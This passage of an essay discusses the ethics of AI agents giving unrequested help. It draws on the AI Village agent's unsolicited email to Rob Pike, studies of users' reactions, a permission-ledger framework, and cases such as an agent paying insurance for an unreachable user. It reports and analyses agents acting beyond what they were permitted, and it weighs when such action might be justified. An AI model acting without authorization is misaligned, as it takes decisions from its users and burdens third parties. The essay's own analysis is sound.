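Pike mainly lost attention, which is harder to describe as a right. People may write to strangers without permission, and many programmers would enjoy a letter from a grateful user. A single email takes perhaps 30 seconds to read, so Binksmith was right that this one wasted little time. But writing a letter usually takes longer than reading it, which limits how many letters anyone receives. Agents remove that limit. If 1,000 groups ran the same experiment on the same famous programmers, each programmer would lose more than eight hours, although each group would take only about half a minute of that time.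 Objecting to the general practice is therefore more convincing than claiming that one email violated Pike's rights.

Willison goes further and argues that only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time. This rule suits thank-you notes, which are worth little unless someone meant them, but it would also forbid an Apple Watch from calling an emergency dispatcher after a fall. No human decides to make that call, yet few people would want to ban it. The dispatcher has taken a job answering such calls, while Pike had not agreed to receive acts of kindness.

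### Asking someone who is awake

The emergency doctrine does not cover Pike, who was in no danger and could have been asked for consent. A thank-you email also meets none of Feinberg's conditions for presuming consent.

The rule about refusals applies more easily to agents than to doctors. Doctors investigate a refusal that would be fatal because they cannot reverse a death. If Matplotlib had rejected a good change by mistake, someone could have submitted it again the following week. So an agent has no comparable excuse for testing whether a maintainer has thought hard enough, and it should accept a refusal given without reasons.

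How an agent should ask for consent is less obvious. Asking a patient interrupts them far less than an operation would, but an email asking Pike whether he would like to be thanked would have taken as much of his attention as the thanks did. When interruption is the main drawback of the help, the agent has to look for permission the person has already given, or for a sign that they object, such as Matplotlib's policy on contributions.

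After the complaints, someone who had written to the AI Village agents suggested a web form on which people could ask for help, and the agents built one. Binksmith had not approved it by the end of that day. With a form like this, people who want to be left alone are not bothered, but only those who hear about it can use it, as was true of the PolyHeme bracelets. This matters little for thank-you notes, because people lose little by not receiving one.

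### How people react to unrequested help

People may find an unrequested offer of help unpleasant, even though it seems respectful because it leaves the decision with them. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested this with 761 full-time workers in the United States, who imagined preparing a presentation for a client. In half of the descriptions, they asked a colleague or ChatGPT for help. In the others, the colleague or ChatGPT offered it unprompted.

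Unrequested help caused more "self-threat", a challenge to people's view of themselves as competent and independent. This made participants less willing to accept the help or use the tool in the future, and they expected less benefit from it. Even when they had asked for help, they found it more threatening from ChatGPT than from a colleague.

A second experiment, with 571 people, compared AI help that users requested, help that the AI offered, and help that it gave automatically. Harari and Amir had thought that an offer might be less threatening than automatic help because the user could decline it. Both were more threatening than requested help, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. This suggests that asking first may not remove the threat, although it does not prove that offers and automatic help feel the same.

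Self-threat is a drawback of offering help that designers should consider, but a person can feel threatened without being wronged. A colleague who asks whether someone needs help may embarrass them without infringing any right. The participants also only read about the help. In a real office, useful slides might have made up for some of the discomfort.

In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) tested PEARL, a working AI helper for *Parallel*, a puzzle game that teaches players how to coordinate programs running at the same time. By default, PEARL gave advice whenever a player made a new link on the board, with no minimum gap between messages, though players could switch this off. Ten people with computer science degrees each played one level with PEARL and another with a display of how other players had approached the puzzle. Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers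 varied which tool went with which level.

At least five of the ten players minimized or abandoned PEARL, and most preferred the display. Four found PEARL's explanations useful in some situations, when they had started the exchange themselves. This fits the view that people prefer help they ask for, but the players also complained that the answers were generic and said they did not trust them. The study did not test a version of PEARL that gave the same advice only on request, so it cannot show how much of the players' dissatisfaction came from the interruptions.

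Unrequested help can also involve other people, as it often does at work. In *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence*, Jung, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) showed four imagined scenarios to 18 people, ten of whom were disabled. In the scenarios, AI tools helped disabled and non-disabled colleagues support one another online. Participants liked tools that pointed out chances to help and spared disabled people from repeatedly explaining their needs. They were less receptive when the AI acted without consent or might misrepresent what someone meant.

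That distinction makes sense for a worker who is hard of hearing. She can ignore a private suggestion to turn on captions, but if the software tells the whole meeting that she needs them, it reveals something she may have wanted to keep quiet. The study had only 18 participants, who reacted to storyboards, so it is better evidence that such objections exist than of how common they are.

### A ledger of permissions

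An agent that works for someone every day soon collects a lot of evidence about what they like, and it could treat this evidence as permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework that keeps evidence and permission separate. At each moment, the agent can stay silent, ask a question, assist by offering something the user can reject, or act by changing something in the world. It estimates what the user needs and how interruptible they are, and updates this estimate after everything the user does. It keeps a separate permission ledger, which records what the agent may do, to which things, for what purpose and until when.

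The ledger changes only when the system verifies that the user has given consent, changed its scope or withdrawn it. In symbols, if *L* is the current ledger, *a* the agent's action and *f* a verified permission event, then

next ledger = *K*(*L*, *a*, *f*),

where *K* is a fixed rule for making the update. Ordinary approval, rejection or silence does not enter the formula.

Suppose a translator lets an agent read her email and draft replies until the end of June. A client writes to move a deadline from Friday to Wednesday, when the translator already has another job due. The agent could stay silent, ask her what she wants to do, draft a reply asking to keep the original date, or send that reply itself.

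| What the translator does | What the agent can infer | Change in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Sends 20 earlier drafts without editing them | She usually likes its wording | None |
| Sends the draft about the deadline | She wanted to keep the Friday date | None |
| Writes "I wish you could just send these" | She may be willing to let it send replies | None until she confirms |
| Confirms that it may answer regular clients about deadlines until June 30 | She wants this kind of help | A new permission with that scope and expiry date |
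| Ignores a report of a reply it sent | She may be busy | None |
| Withdraws the permission | She no longer wants this help | The permission ends |

The agent may not send the reply until the user confirms, however sure it is that she would approve. It can choose only actions that the ledger allows and that keep the risk of severe harm below a set limit. It then compares the best of these with staying silent, taking into account how much an interruption would disrupt her. Staying silent has some value because the agent may learn more by waiting. For example, the client might write again, or the user might notice the clash herself.

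Under Horvitz's threshold, a large enough expected benefit could justify an unauthorized reply. The ledger rules out such replies before the agent compares benefits. The fall alarm lacked this kind of constraint.

One argument for relying on past behavior is that asking is tiresome. Suppose the agent drafts 20 replies a day and correctly predicts 98 percent of the time whether the translator would send one as written. If it sends every reply she would probably approve, and all its errors are unwanted messages, it sends about 146 of them a year. If she instead spends five seconds approving each reply, she spends about 10 hours a year. Many people would accept those unwanted messages to save 10 hours, at least when the messages are trivial.

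Conduct can also amount to real consent, as when a patient holds out her arm for an injection, but her gesture covers only the injection the nurse is about to give. Similarly, a translator who reads and approves 20 drafts by an AI agent has not agreed to let it send the next one unread. Her past approvals are good evidence of what she would say, but the decision is still hers.

The ledger can avoid most of the 10 hours if the agent uses past behavior to decide what to ask. After the user leaves 20 drafts unedited, the agent could ask once whether it may send routine replies to regular clients. She would then choose how much risk to accept and could exclude the client she finds difficult. The system still has to explain the permission well, because clicking "yes" does not show that she understood what she was allowing.

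Tang and colleagues offer the framework mainly as a way to analyze and compare systems, so it is not yet clear how well people would manage such a ledger in practice. It is also designed around the user's permission, but what she permits may burden other people. Sage, for example, had given the AI Village agents email accounts and told them to be kind to people. A ledger that recorded only the project's permission would have allowed the email to Pike.

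### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude discusses a user who asks for help with one bug in a program. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing that one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec uses almost the same example and says the model should mention a second bug instead of ignoring it or fixing it without consulting the user.

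In the permission ledger's terms, both companies prefer that a model assist rather than act when it goes beyond a request. This is a sensible default because the user can ignore a one-sentence mention of a bug, whereas an unannounced repair may break something that depended on the old behavior. The user may even have left the bug alone on purpose, as Shambaugh did with his exercise for beginners.

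In these examples, a model does more than its user asked. The AI Village agent, however, arguably did what it was told, at least until it stopped checking whether people appreciated its kindness. It overlooked the wishes of Pike, who had given it no instructions. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider the interests of people other than those it is working for. That version of the constitution came out after the agent emailed Pike at Christmas, so the email is not evidence of whether Claude follows it.

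### People who do not know they need help

There are good reasons not to make agents wait for a request. Tang and colleagues note that users may fail to notice a need, or to put it into words, in time. Jung and colleagues cite research in which disabled workers kept quiet about their needs because they feared stigma or did not want to seem less capable or become a burden. Their coworkers were often willing to help but unsure when to offer. If help always depends on a request, it will go mainly to people who understand their situation and feel safe asking.

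Suppose a woman asks an agent to correct the spelling in a contract before she signs it. The agent finds a clause that makes her personally responsible for her company's debts, and nothing in her messages suggests that she has noticed it. The agent should tell her, because correcting the spelling without mentioning the clause would fail her badly, even though it is exactly what she asked for. She can still sign the contract, but she will be better informed when she decides, like the man on Mill's bridge once someone has warned him.

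This argument supports informing people more than acting for them. If the agent deleted the clause or wrote to the other company, it would be taking over her negotiation, and she may have accepted the clause in return for something else. The experiments on self-threat suggest that even warnings can do harm, and an agent that comments on every awkward sentence may lead her to ignore the one comment that matters. The case for speaking up is much stronger when she could lose her savings than when her slides could look better.

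The hardest cases arise when telling the person would come too late to help. Suppose the same woman is unreachable on a long flight when her agent sees that her home insurance will lapse at midnight because her card has expired. The agent has her new card details but no permission to make payments. She has renewed the policy every year for a decade. Under a strict permission ledger, the agent could not pay, although she would almost certainly want it to.

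Lord Goff's principle of necessity might favor paying, since the agent cannot reach her and a reasonable person looking after her affairs would probably renew the policy. But he also excluded officious intervention, so if her husband shares the house and the agent is able and permitted to contact him, it should tell him and let him pay. If the agent cannot reach anyone, a small payment that she can cancel the next day seems easier to justify than leaving her house uninsured.

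Allowing this exception is risky because the agent itself would judge whether the need was urgent and the payment small. An agent with instructions like MJ Rathbun's might treat too many situations as emergencies. The translator and the woman on the flight could both reduce this risk by deciding in advance what an agent may do when it cannot reach them, and how much it may spend. The agent could ask about this when they first set it up and have time to answer.
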